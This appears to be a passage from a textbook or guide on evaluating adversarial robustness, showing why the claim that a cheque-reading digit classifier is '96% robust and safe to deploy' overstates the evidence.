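It would be an overstatement to write that "the cheque reader is 96% robust to adversarial attacks and safe to deploy." The 96% is 100% minus the attack success rate, which does not count digits the model misread before the attack or those it misread as lower ones. Robust accuracy at this budget is 90.2%, which is itself an upper bound. The claim also omits the patches and the budget, although accuracy falls to 41% at ε = 0.4. "Safe to deploy" describes the whole app, but the bank tested only the classifier. Croce and colleagues similarly warn that a good score on their leaderboard does not guarantee that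 a model is safe in real use.
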